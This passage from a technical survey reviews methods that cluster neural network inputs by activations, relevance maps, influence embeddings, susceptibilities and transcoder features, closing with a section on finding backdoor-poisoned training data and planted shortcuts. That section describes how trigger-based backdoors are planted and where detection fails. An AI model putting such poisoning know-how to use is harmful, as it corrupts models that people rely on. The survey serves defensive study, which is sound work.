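ACE finds clusters, but it turns each one back into a direction to score it. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) explains how this can miss a concept. For example, the last hidden layer of a classifier for four animals might put tigers at (0, 0), zebras at (1, 1), lions at (1, 0) and cows at (0, 1). A straight line can separate each animal from the other three, which is all the classifier needs. But the striped animals are at opposite corners of the square, so no straight line separates them from the plain ones. Stripes therefore have no direction in this layer, although a region in two parts would contain them.

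Crabbé and van der Schaar define such a region by comparing how close a vector h is to examples with and without the concept:

ρ(h) = (1/N) Σ κ(h, pᵢ) − (1/N) Σ κ(h, nᵢ)

Here pᵢ and nᵢ are the vectors of N positive and N negative examples, and κ is a kernel, a function that is large for nearby vectors and small for distant ones. In the example, ρ is positive around the tigers and zebras. For efficiency, a support vector classifier with the same kernel draws the actual boundary. A class's TCAR score is the share of its inputs that fall inside the boundary.

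TCAR scores correlated more closely than TCAV scores with the true share of each class that had the concept, according to human annotations. The correlations for TCAR were 1.00 on handwritten digits, 0.99 on heartbeats and 0.86 on birds. For TCAV they were 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52, and TCAV wrongly linked American crows with yellow wings.

The comparison favours TCAR, however, because TCAR measures how often a concept is present and the test uses presence as the right answer. TCAV is meant to measure whether the concept affects the output. Grass could be present in every picture of a cow without affecting the classification. The results are good evidence that regions are better than directions at describing where a layer represents a concept, but they don't show whether the network uses the concept.

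The same caution applies to their medical example. Classifiers could identify a patient's cancer grade with 90% to 100% accuracy from the activation vectors of a network trained to predict deaths from prostate cancer, although nobody had given the network the grades. But doctors calculate the grade from two scores that were among the network's inputs, so a network that just preserved those scores could pass this test.

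Chang, Kwon and Choi (2024), in *Understanding Distributed Representations of Concepts in Deep Neural Networks without Supervision*, group inputs into regions by how the network processes them. In a ReLU network, each neuron is on or off for a given input. If two inputs switch on the same neurons in all the later layers, the rest of the network applies the same linear calculation to both. Chang and colleagues therefore measure the distance between inputs by counting the neurons whose states differ. They find the five to ten images nearest a target, then select about 9 to 15 neurons that have the same state in all of them and usually the opposite state in other images. An image belongs to the region if all the selected neurons have those same states for it.

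One of their regions contained images, drawn from several classes, of people holding sticklike objects. By cosine distance, a prayer rug was one of the four nearest neighbours of a stage photograph, but by the on-off count, 375 training images were closer to the photograph than the rug was. This comparison directly tests the assumption that similar vectors receive similar processing. The final regions provide a weaker guarantee than the on-off count does, since images that agree on a dozen neurons can still differ on thousands of others.

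### A thousand word clusters in BERT

Text already comes divided into words, so it doesn't need ACE's segmentation step. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues took about 210,000 word occurrences from news sentences. They left out function words, words that occurred only once and words that occurred more than ten times. They then used Ward's criterion to form 1,000 clusters at each layer.

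Three annotators examined 279 randomly chosen clusters from the last layer, along with the sentences the words came from. They decided whether each cluster was meaningful, and whether it would still be meaningful when combined with its neighbour in the tree. If they answered yes, they chose a label from a shared list or added a new one. The labels had several levels, such as *semantic: entertainment: sport: ice hockey*, and a cluster could have more than one. A cluster of country names, for instance, could also have a label for capital letters.

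The annotators found 243 of the clusters (87.1%) meaningful. They also judged that 142 of 187 pairs of neighbouring clusters made sense when combined. Agreement between annotators, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.61 for the single clusters and 0.64 for the pairs. Fleiss's kappa is interpreted like Cohen's but allows more than two raters.

Dalvi and colleagues also compared all 1,000 last-layer clusters with existing linguistic categories. They counted a match if at least 90% of a cluster's words belonged to the category.

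| Type of category | Clusters that matched |
|---|---|
| Part of speech | 30% |
| Upper or lower case | 23% |
| Semantic tag | 10% |
| WordNet, a dictionary of word meanings | 3.9% |
| Shared suffix | 0.5% |

When they merged the parts of speech into nine broad ones, the first figure rose to 50%.

The annotators named almost three times as many clusters as the automatic comparison matched, probably in part because their criterion was looser. They could accept any relation that came to mind, while the automatic comparison required 90% agreement with a fixed list of linguistic categories. Some of the gap is real, because several clusters followed distinctions missing from the lists, such as the one between land, sea and flying animals. The annotators saw no decoys like those in the test of the Qwen tree, so there is no null baseline for the 87%. Leaving out common words may help explain why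 152 of the 174 labels concerned meaning and only one concerned syntax.

### Explaining a prediction by its cluster

*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024) uses such clusters to explain individual predictions. Its method, LACOAT, first clusters the word vectors from a model's training data. For a new input, it finds the most important tokens using integrated gradients, which divides the credit for an output among the tokens. A simple classifier then assigns their vectors to clusters. If the important word is *trump*, the other words in its cluster can show whether the model represented it as a verb or a name.

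When a BERT-style model classifies a whole text, the most important vector in the last layer usually belongs to a special token that summarises the text. The explanation of a film review's rating then consists of other reviews from the same cluster.

To test whether the model uses the cluster, Yu and colleagues subtracted the cluster's mean from this summary vector. They compared the effect with that of subtracting random vectors of the same length. For RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, the share of predictions that changed was:

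| Task | Cluster mean | Random vector |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 44.0% | 0.1% |
| Toxic comments | 46.4% | 0.1% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 8.8% | 0.6% |

The cluster mean clearly contains something the model uses, but it may not be what distinguishes that cluster from the others. In RoBERTa's last layer, 95% of the sentiment clusters came almost entirely from positive reviews or almost entirely from negative ones. Subtracting the mean of a positive cluster removes what positive reviews have in common, so subtracting the mean of another positive cluster might have had the same effect. Subtracting the mean of a different cluster with the same rating would be a better control.

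Later results fit this explanation. In their 2026 paper on learned codebooks, Yu and colleagues compared three ways of forming the clusters. They removed only the part of the vector that lay along the cluster's direction c:

x′ = x − (x · c / ‖c‖²) c

*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* had already adopted this form of removal, on the grounds that it is more targeted than subtraction. With RoBERTa on news topics, removing concepts changed the model's confidence by 0.726 when they came from the codebook, 0.722 when they came from LACOAT's clusters and 0.718 when they came from k-means. These differences would probably be larger if the details of the clusters mattered. With Llama-2, which was not fine-tuned for the tasks, removing LACOAT's concepts changed confidence by only 0.03 to 0.08. The large effects in fine-tuned classifiers are therefore weak evidence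 about how general language models use their clusters.

### What a name can miss

LACOAT also asks a language model to describe how the cluster relates to the input. Four people judged the results for 50 predictions. The cluster helped them understand the prediction in 44 cases, but the written description helped in only 17, including just one of the 22 cases where the prediction was wrong. Yu and colleagues deliberately didn't tell the language model the prediction. When they included it, the language model justified the prediction whether it was right or wrong.

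A name is a guess based on a sample of members, and several names can fit the same sample. One BERT cluster contained *Moms*, *Granny* and *Aunt* along with *housekeeper*, *Maid* and *Nanny*. Dalvi and colleagues called it feminine roles and took it as a sign of bias. "People who look after a household" would fit these words equally well. *Actress* fits only the first name and *butler* only the second, so a researcher could test the names by checking which word's vectors are closer to the cluster. Even the better name might not describe what later layers use. Testing that would require an intervention that changes the gender and leaves the household role alone, or the reverse.

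Labels also depend on what the labeller sees. In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, a language model that saw tokens without the surrounding code labelled a cluster of < symbols as opening brackets, although they marked restrictions on data types.

One can test a label by using it to sort new inputs. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) describes such a test on 64 clusters of texts. A language model wrote each label after seeing texts near the cluster's centroid and, for contrast, texts from neighbouring clusters. It then assigned new texts to clusters using only the labels, and got 56% right, compared with 1.6% by chance. The labels are therefore informative but imperfect, though some errors may occur because two clusters contain the same kind of text, not because a label is poor.

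ACE produced this kind of duplication when it identified wavy, calm and shiny sea as three separate concepts with similarly high TCAV scores. Ghorbani and colleagues leave open whether the network treats them differently or they should be merged. Merging can hide a distinction the network makes. For example, *ConceptX* (2022), a tool for labelling word clusters, lets annotators combine neighbouring clusters of Hindu and Muslim names into one concept, but a model could still respond differently to the two clusters. It is safer to keep the original clusters and record the merged name at a higher level, as the BERT annotators did.

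A cluster can also mix several concepts. Clustering at a finer resolution reduces this problem but risks producing more duplicate clusters for the same concept. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* clusters short descriptions of text instead of activations, and deals with both problems by discarding incoherent clusters and then merging near-duplicates. This gives a tidier list, but in a study of a network's activations, the discarded clusters might be ones the network uses in a way people don't recognise.

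Many inputs may not belong to any cluster worth naming. When Specht and colleagues clustered tokens with HDBSCAN, a median of 45% of tokens landed in a cluster, across models and layers. This share fell from about 65% in early layers to about 40% in later ones, so even perfect names for the later clusters would not describe most of the tokens.

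## Grouping inputs by why the model answered as it did

An image classifier can label two photographs "horse" for different reasons even when their activation vectors are similar. It may rely on the animal in one and on a line of text in the corner of the other. Activation vectors also reflect properties that barely affect the output, so some researchers cluster inputs using information more closely tied to the reason for the answer, such as which pixels contributed to it, which training examples shaped it, or which parts of the model it depends on.

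Suppose the model computes a score as 0.1 times the first coordinate of an activation vector plus 5 times the second. For the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) from the discussion of cosine similarity, the coordinates' contributions to the score are (1, 5) and (1, −5). The activation vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but the contribution vectors have a cosine similarity of −0.92.

### Clustering maps of the pixels that mattered

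Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). It clusters relevance maps, which give each pixel a share of the credit for a classifier's score. To make the maps, they used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the score and works backwards through the layers. At each step, it divides the relevance of a neuron j among the neurons that feed into it:

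Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ) Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j. If a neuron with a relevance of 3 received contributions of 4 and 2, LRP gives their sources relevances of 2 and 1. The relevances of all the pixels add up to the original score.

SpRAy then works on one class at a time:

1. Compute a relevance map for every image of the class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
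3. Link each map to the maps most like it, and apply spectral clustering, which finds groups from the eigenvalues of this graph.
4. Look for a large gap between successive eigenvalues. A graph with four completely separate groups has exactly four eigenvalues of zero, so four small eigenvalues followed by a much larger one suggest four groups.
5. Show the clusters to a person, if useful with a t-SNE plot.

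The best-known result concerns PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of its horse pictures carry a source tag, a line of text crediting the source. SpRAy found four groups among the relevance maps for "horse". The classifier relied on the horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding in another, and on the source tag in the other two, one of portrait-format pictures and one of landscape-format pictures. The classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply when Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of horse pictures, and its answer changed from "car" to "horse" when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari.

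This classifier used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches, rather than a neural network. A deep network trained on the same photographs relied on the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly affected it. The researchers already knew about the tag from reading individual relevance maps, so the horse result shows that SpRAy can recover a known fault.

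SpRAy's result for aeroplanes is better evidence that it can find shortcuts people had missed. The deep network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the others at the edges. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. People hadn't noticed this when they looked through relevance maps for all 20 classes, but SpRAy revealed it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

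The two clusters for the tag point to a weakness of the method. The classifier relied on the tag in both, but the tag fell in different places on the shrunken maps. Conversely, two different objects in the same place can produce similar maps, because a relevance map shows only where the evidence is.

The maps also depend on the rule LRP uses to divide the credit. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) used three versions of the rule in different layers of one network. It also cites work showing that a model can be altered so that its maps become arbitrary while its predictions stay the same. Changing the image, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the tag and the padding, is therefore an essential check.

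Anders and colleagues extended SpRAy to datasets such as ImageNet, which has too many classes for a person to inspect every list of eigenvalues. For each class, they form several clusterings, measure how far apart the clusters are compared with the spread inside them, and average the results. They inspect the classes with the highest averages first. But a class can also split for good reasons, as when Lapuschkin and colleagues found that a network recognised some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow.

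### Clustering by influential training examples

A wrong answer can also have its cause in the training data. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, treat two test inputs as wrong for the same reason if the same training examples influenced them in the same way. The influence of a training example z′ on a test input z is

I(z′, z) = g(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

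where g is the gradient of an example's loss with respect to the model's weights, and H describes the curvature of the average training loss. The result estimates how much the loss on z would rise if one removed z′ and trained the model again.

Listing the influence of every training example would give each test input a vector as long as the training set. Wang and colleagues instead approximate H⁻¹ by MΛ⁻¹Mᵀ, where M has only 100 columns and Λ is diagonal. Each input then gets an influence embedding of 100 numbers:

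μ(z) = Λ^(−1/2) Mᵀ g(z)

The dot product of two embeddings is the estimated influence of one example on the other. Inputs with similar embeddings must have similar full lists of influences, so Wang and colleagues run k-means on the embeddings.

#### What the labels add

The method separates some inputs that activations can't. If we consider only the weights of the last layer, the dot product of two gradients is

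(e · e′)(x · x′)

Here x is the activation vector going into the layer, and e is the correct label minus the predicted probabilities. Suppose three pictures have the same activation vector, and the classifier gives each a 90% probability of being a horse and 10% of being a cow. The first picture shows a horse, so its e is (0.1, −0.1). The other two show cows, so their e is (−0.9, 0.9). The product e · e′ is 1.62 for the two cows and −0.18 for the horse paired with either cow. Clustering the activations would put all three pictures together, while clustering the influence embeddings would separate the two mistakes from the correct answer.

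That extra information comes from the labels, not from inside the network. The formula also implies that inputs the model gets right with high confidence have gradients near zero, regardless of their content. This may explain why, compared with those of Domino, a competing method, the high-accuracy clusters contained a wider mix of labels and the error clusters a narrower mix.

#### Test results

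Wang and colleagues compared their method, which uses influence embeddings, with Domino on 1,235 models with planted faults. Domino clusters embeddings from CLIP, a separate model trained on images and text. The score was the share of a cluster's top ten members that belonged to the faulty group. Influence embeddings scored higher in eight of nine combinations of data and fault. On natural images with an under-represented group, for example, they scored 0.65 and Domino scored 0.40. The exception was medical time series with wrong labels, where they scored 0.81 and Domino scored 0.90.

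A synthetic test in which models had to detect a square gives a closer comparison with activations. PlaneSpot, which uses the model's last-layer vectors and its confidence, found 85% of the planted weaknesses, and influence embeddings found 91%. But influence embeddings also had a higher false discovery rate, 0.15 compared with PlaneSpot's 0.07, so the test doesn't show that they are clearly better overall than activations.

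One cluster from an ImageNet classifier mixed vine snakes with analogue clocks. To explain it, Wang and colleagues looked up the training images that most increased the loss on the cluster. All those they displayed contained a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake. In another test, they added either a tag, a stripe or blur to every training X-ray from one of five age groups, but to none of the test X-rays. Each time, the worst cluster of test errors came from that age group, and around 80% of the training images that most harmed performance on it carried the added signal.

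On a set of news articles, nine clusters contained 452 texts, of which the model got only 3% right. These clusters held over 90% of the model's 475 mistakes. The embeddings use the correct labels, which makes this result less impressive. In one cluster, every text was about business and the model had always answered "world". A table of correct and predicted labels would have isolated the same kind of mistake. The clusters add information to such a table when they divide a group of mistakes by cause or, as with the clocks and snakes, join two groups with the same cause.

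The influence formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that removing one example changes the model only slightly. To save time, Wang and colleagues also estimated H from part of the training data and sometimes used the gradients of only a few layers. The method can't find a kind of error that is missing from the test set, and a person still has to work out which property of the harmful training examples matters.

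### Clustering by how the model's parts respond

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, cluster tokens by their susceptibilities. A susceptibility measures how one component of the model, such as an attention head, would respond if a particular token in its context became slightly more common in the training data. For a context x, the token y that follows it and a component C, it is

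χ = −Cov[ φ(w), ℓ(w) − L(w) ]

The covariance is over many sets of weights w close to the trained ones. For each set, φ is the rise in average loss when only C's weights change, ℓ is the loss on this token, and L is the average loss.

Suppose three altered versions of an attention head raise the average loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If the loss on one token exceeds the average by 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 in these versions, the two sets of numbers have a covariance of 0.033 and the susceptibility is −0.033, which means that damage to the head harms this prediction more than most. If the excess instead falls from 0.5 to 0.4 to 0.3 across the same versions, the susceptibility is about +0.007.

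The same covariance describes how the average of φ responds to a change in the data. Counting a token more heavily in training makes model weights that predict it badly less likely, so if those weights also have a high φ, the average of φ falls. This holds only for small changes. Gordon and colleagues estimated the covariances from 400 samples of the weights, produced by noisy training steps that favour a low loss. They analysed 32 components of Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, so each token gets a vector of 32 susceptibilities.

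They also give a theoretical reason to expect clusters. Next-token probabilities in a body of text can be broken down into patterns, such as the choice between a capitalised word and a new line after a full stop. Apart from a constant, a token's susceptibility vector is the sum of the model's responses to these patterns, weighted by how much each pattern accounts for the token. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore have similar vectors. Tokens that differ only in a pattern the model hasn't learned may also have similar vectors. Nobody can compute the patterns for real text, because that would require the true probability of every continuation, so the match between a cluster and a pattern remains a hypothesis.

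#### Finding the clusters in a graph

Gordon and colleagues sampled 60,000 tokens in context from each of 13 parts of the Pile, or 780,000 in total. They standardised each component's susceptibilities, subtracted each token's own average, and linked every token to its 45 nearest neighbours, with stronger links for closer pairs. They then looked for sets with low conductance:

conductance = weight of links leaving the set / total weight of links of its members

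A set whose members' links add up to 100, of which 10 lead outside, has a conductance of 0.1. (For sets that make up more than half of the graph, the denominator is the total for the rest of the graph.)

The algorithm starts from a random token and simulates a walk along the links, occasionally jumping back to the start. It ranks tokens by how often the walk visits them and cuts the ranking where the conductance is lowest. If the resulting set includes over 99% of the tokens reached, the start was in a dense mass without clear boundaries, and the algorithm removes those tokens from the pool of starting points. If the set has fewer than 20 members, the algorithm removes only the starting token. Otherwise it saves the set as a cluster. It stops when less than 0.1% of the tokens remain in the pool.

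Like HDBSCAN, this procedure can leave some tokens unclustered. It found 510 clusters averaging 976 members each, which together would hold about 64% of the tokens.

#### What the 510 clusters contain

Many clusters separate different uses of the same token. Asterisks used for multiplication and asterisks that mark italics fall in different clusters, as do *00* in a time of day and *00* in a hexadecimal number. Other clusters group different tokens that have the same role, such as *will*, *must*, *should* and *would* after a subject. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that fitted over 90% of their members.

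However, the tokens in a cluster were, on average, only as varied as a set of two or three equally common tokens, so many of the clusters would be recognisable from spelling alone. Susceptibilities also aren't the only way to separate uses of one token, since the Qwen tree did this for *in* using only activations.

Just before a prediction, a model has one activation vector for the context, whatever token comes next. Susceptibilities are defined for the context and the next token together, so they can differ between two continuations of the same text. Gordon and colleagues compare their clusters with SAE features but not with clusters of activations, so it is an open question whether this difference leads to better clusters.

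To test whether the sampling of the weights matters, they replaced the samples that favour a low loss with plain random noise. This produced only 288 clusters, and opening and closing quotation marks no longer fell into separate clusters.

#### The match with SAE features

Gordon and colleagues found a matching SAE feature for 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%). They took up to 30 members of each cluster and counted a match if the same feature was unusually active at the chosen token in at least 80% of them. A feature was unusually active if its activation at that token was in the top tenth of positions in a window of about 60 tokens and above a small minimum. Nearly all the matching features were active on less than 5% of tokens from other clusters.

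The SAEs came from a different model, Pythia-70M, because none were available for Pythia-14M. This could have lowered the match rate. But the SAEs covered three layers with 32,768 features each, and a cluster made up of one token could match a feature that simply detects that token. A useful null baseline would be the match rate for random groups of tokens with the same spellings as each cluster. Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into the figure. An input usually activates several SAE features but belongs to at most one cluster, so even two accurate methods wouldn't match one to one.

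The clusters also partly carried over to larger models. When Gordon and colleagues rebuilt the graph with susceptibilities from models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, the original clusters had a conductance well below 1, compared with about 1 for random sets. But running the whole procedure on the larger models gave only 241 to 358 clusters. Harder sampling, noisier distances and a wider range of learned patterns could all have contributed to the lower number.

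### Clustering by mechanism

Researchers can also cluster inputs or outputs by the internal features that produced a result. Two methods do this with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to reproduce an MLP's computation rather than reconstruct an activation vector.

#### Continuations of one prompt

Cho and colleagues, whose finding that meaning and mechanism can diverge came up earlier, propose a way to cluster by both at once. They sample 500 different continuations of a prompt, each up to 20 tokens long, and give each one two vectors. One comes from a text-embedding model and represents meaning. The other has an entry for each transcoder feature active in the prompt, calculated as the feature's activation times the gradient of the continuation's average score. The clustering minimises

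H + β [ γDₑ + (1 − γ)Dₐ ]

H is the entropy of the cluster sizes, which tends to grow with the number of clusters. Dₑ measures the spread in meaning within clusters, and Dₐ measures the spread in mechanism. A larger β gives more clusters, and γ sets the balance between the two kinds of spread. The algorithm starts with one cluster and splits clusters whenever that lowers the total.

In one example, Qwen3-8B answered a question about who sang a particular song. The three coarsest clusters differed in style: answers in one named a solo artist and put the song title in bold, answers in another named a band and included a description, and answers in the third had little formatting. The singers named varied widely within each cluster, so the clusters grouped answers that contradict one another but that the model appears to produce in a similar way.

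Cho and colleagues report that their method had a lower combined spread than k-means in 94% of settings, but the comparison is hard to interpret. In one setting, their method put nearly all inputs in one cluster and had a mechanism spread of 18.85, while k-means with more clusters had 45.08. Dividing data into more clusters can't increase this kind of spread if each cluster uses its best centre. Much of the difference is probably because the new method uses medians as centres, while k-means uses means, which suit this measure less well.

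Their interventions are better evidence. For each cluster, they took the most typical continuation, found the five or ten prompt features that mattered most to it, and strengthened or weakened those features. On a set of ambiguous questions, the strength of the change correlated with the shift towards the cluster at 0.20 to 0.35, depending on the settings. The correlation was 0.10 to 0.22 when they used a random member of the cluster instead of the most typical one, and near zero when the clusters were based on meaning alone.

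This advantage didn't carry over to MMLU exam questions. With Qwen3-4B, a random member worked as well as the typical one, and with Qwen3-8B, all the correlations were close to zero. So the evidence that these clusters correspond to usable mechanisms is mixed.

The gradients are only a linear approximation and cover only the prompt's direct effect. Later tokens also depend on what the model has already written. In a check on Qwen3-4B, the generated text had more influence than the prompt by about the thirtieth token, so the method is better suited to short answers than to long reasoning.

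#### Inputs that activate one feature

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents CircuitLens, which combines the feature-centric and input-centric approaches. CircuitLens starts from one transcoder feature and clusters the inputs that activate it by what caused the activation. For each of 100 inputs, it lists the earlier features and attention heads that contributed most. It measures the similarity of two lists by dividing the number of items they share by the number of distinct items across both. For example, lists of four and five items with three in common have a similarity of 3/6. It then groups the inputs using DBSCAN, a relative of HDBSCAN.

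In Gemma-2-2B, features averaged 1.05 clusters in the first layer, 4.5 in layer 7, 2.8 in layer 12 and 2.95 in layer 21. So a feature in a middle layer can become active through several routes, and its activation value alone doesn't show which. For example, the inputs for one layer-12 feature had no obvious common theme. Keeping only the tokens that contributed through attention showed that the feature responds to things already mentioned in the text or marked with words such as *the*, *this* or *former*. But the cluster counts depend on the algorithm's settings, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm may divide features too finely.

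### Cost and scale

Collecting activation vectors takes one forward pass per input. Every method in this section needs more:

| Clustered quantity | Main cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance maps (SpRAy) | A forward and a backward pass per image and class | Deep image classifiers |
| Influence embeddings | 500 steps to approximate the curvature, then a gradient per input | BERT base, about 110 million parameters |
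| Susceptibilities | Losses on every token for hundreds of altered copies of the model | 1.4 billion parameters |
| Meaning and mechanism | Gradients for 500 continuations of each prompt | 8 billion parameters |
| Causes of one feature's activity | Contributions to the feature on 100 inputs | About 2 billion parameters |

Susceptibilities require an especially large amount of compute. Gordon and colleagues used 16 H200 GPUs for Pythia-14M and 40 for the 1.4-billion-parameter model, for up to five days per run, or at most 1,920 and 4,800 GPU-hours respectively. By comparison, the Qwen tree covered about 30 times as many tokens, from a model about 500 times the size of Pythia-14M.

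## Searching a dataset for poisoned examples, shortcuts and weak spots

Clustering can help a developer find out whether someone has tampered with the training data, whether a network relies on an accidental cue, or which kinds of input it gets wrong. The developer doesn't need a full account of how the network works. If the problem inputs share a cluster, the developer can find them by looking at a few groups instead of thousands of separate inputs.

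### Poisoned training data

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a network misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger. An attacker can create one by adding altered examples to the training data, such as pictures of stop signs with stickers on them, labeled "speed limit". The network still classifies ordinary stop signs correctly, so normal tests don't reveal the problem.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, looked for such examples in the network's activations. A real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker get the same answer for different reasons, and they expected this difference to show in the last hidden layer. Their method has six steps:

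1. Train the network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training example through it and save the activation vector from the last hidden layer.
3. Split the vectors by label, and treat each label separately.
4. Reduce each vector to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for directions that vary independently of one another.
5. Run k-means with k = 2.
6. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

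The last step matters because k-means also splits clean data in two. The quickest check is cluster size. In these tests, poisoned examples almost always formed their own cluster, so a label with 15% poison split 15/85, while clean labels usually split more evenly. Another check is the silhouette score, which measures how tight the clusters are. It was at most 0.11 for clean labels and usually higher for poisoned ones.

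The slowest check is to train a new network without the suspicious cluster and have it classify the examples in that cluster. It should give most clean examples the label they already had, and most poisoned ones the label of the class they came from.

Only the slow check worked every time. For one label, warning signs, Chen and colleagues used 30% poison, and both quick checks gave almost the same result as for clean pictures of the handwritten digit 4:

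| | Poisoned warning signs | Clean 4s |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images in the smaller cluster | 29% | 30% |
| Silhouette | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Excluded images that kept their label | 1% | 86% |

Chen and colleagues suggest a silhouette threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. This threshold applies only to vectors prepared in this way, because data without any gaps can score much higher.

In a set of handwritten digits with 10% poison, clustering the network's internal representations separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels in the same way gave 58.6%, so the separation came mostly from what the network had learned. Clustering representations also reached 100% accuracy on traffic signs and on film reviews.

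The method worked even when the clean examples of a label were varied. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one label and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. K-means separated the poison with 99.9% accuracy, rather than splitting the clean digits from each other. Their explanation is that the network had to learn to tell a 4 from the merged label, but not a 7 from an 8.

After finding the poisoned digits, the researchers corrected the labels and trained the network for another 14 passes through the corrected examples, compared with 80 passes through the full dataset to train from scratch. The error rate on a mixture of clean and poisoned digits fell from over 30% to below 2%.

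These results are now mainly of historical interest. The networks were small and the triggers were conspicuous, such as a nonsense word at the end of a film review. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) confirmed that poisoned and clean examples separate under a range of earlier attacks, but also showed that they do not always separate. In their survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) warn that each defence usually works well only against the kind of attack it assumes.

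A clean result from Activation Clustering doesn't show that a dataset is safe, and the method's near-perfect scores from 2018 are weak evidence of how well it would protect a current model. It's also unclear how to apply the method to the general text that language models learn from, because that text has no class labels to split it by.

### A planted shortcut

Shortcuts can do similar damage without an attacker. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the task, like the source tag on the horse photographs that SpRAy detected. Kroeger and Bindschaedler planted a shortcut to test whether cluster paths, which record the cluster an image falls into at each layer, would reveal it.

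A small classifier was trained to tell cats from dogs using pictures in which most cats had a red patch and most dogs had a blue one. It was right on 96.5% of test images patched the same way. When the patch colours were random, its accuracy fell to 54%, barely better than guessing, so it had learned very little about the animals.

Kroeger and Bindschaedler then ran k-means on 10,000 images at four layers, with two clusters at each of the first three layers and three at the last. This allows 24 paths, but nearly all the images followed one of three:

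| Path | Images | Cats | Dogs | Patch colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | Blue on all but 2 |
| 1→0→0→0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | Red on all but 5 |
| 1→0→0→2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | Many colours |

The colour and the animal agree in most of these images, so only the exceptions can show which of the two the paths follow. At least 50 of the 52 cats on the first path must have had a blue patch, and at least 36 of the 41 dogs on the second must have had a red one. These animals took the path that matched their patch.

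The sequence of clusters adds little in this case. In the three main paths, the first three layers only separate blue patches from everything else, and the last layer alone is enough to tell the paths apart.

The class labels wouldn't have exposed the shortcut either. With the usual patches, 96% of test images belonged to the most common class on their path, but a network that really recognised cats and dogs could produce the same figure. Someone has to look at the images and notice the patches. Kroeger and Bindschaedler knew about them in advance, and they used three clusters at the last layer because they had tried different numbers and found a group that fitted neither colour rule. The experiment is good evidence that clusters can display a dominant, visible cue, but weaker evidence that they would help someone find an unknown one.

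### Shortcuts with few exceptions

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* uses a harder test. Its datasets include faces and medical images, and in most of them the researchers controlled how often a misleading cue matched the class. In the harder version of each controlled dataset, the cue matched the class in 98% of 1,000 images. Only ten images in each class broke the pattern, and eight of those ten were in the training set.

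Ordinary testing can miss such a shortcut. In one task, the classifier had to judge the brightness of a small square, but the brightness of the background nearly always predicted the answer. The classifier scored 97.5% on validation images with the same pattern and 51.1% on test images without it.

The researchers used SpRAy, which clusters maps of the evidence behind each decision, to work out which images contained the cue. They got usable labels for both classes in five of the nine dataset versions. The labels were nearly perfect when the cue was background brightness. When the cue was a watermark on pictures of faces, SpRAy put 30 unsmiling faces in the group with a bold watermark, but only 20% of them belonged there. When the task was to recognise blond hair and the cue was gender, the researchers couldn't get any usable labels.

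Even the usable labels depended heavily on human judgment. K-means, agglomerative clustering, DBSCAN and HDBSCAN almost never produced good enough groups, possibly because the groups differed so much in size. The researchers instead drew boundaries by hand on t-SNE and UMAP plots, after trying many layers and settings. They knew what cue they were looking for and doubt that someone who didn't could get the same results.

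SpRAy sometimes grouped images by a cue other than the intended one. In a set of tissue images, the intended cue was the colour cast produced by each hospital's equipment, but SpRAy picked out a few images with a black bar across them. In the blond-hair task, it grouped faces by background colour. The study counts these groupings as failures because they didn't match the intended labels. But they might be useful to a developer looking for unknown shortcuts, since the black bar appeared in only one class. The developer would then need to change the bar or the background and check whether the classifier's predictions changed.

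#### Correcting the classifier

The study also compared five ways of correcting a classifier that relies on a shortcut. Four require information about which images contain the cue. The fifth, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), edits each image until the classifier's prediction changes. A teacher then judges whether the class has really changed. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with its original label.

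The researchers scored each method by its average accuracy over the four combinations of class and cue. CFKD did best on six of the nine dataset versions, even when the other methods had the true cue labels. It raised the score from 51.1% to 94.5% in the task with the small square, but made no difference on one version of the tissue images.

However, CFKD had an advantage because its teacher, a stand-in for a human expert, was a second model trained on data without the shortcut. Sidney Bender, one of the study's two authors, also helped develop CFKD.

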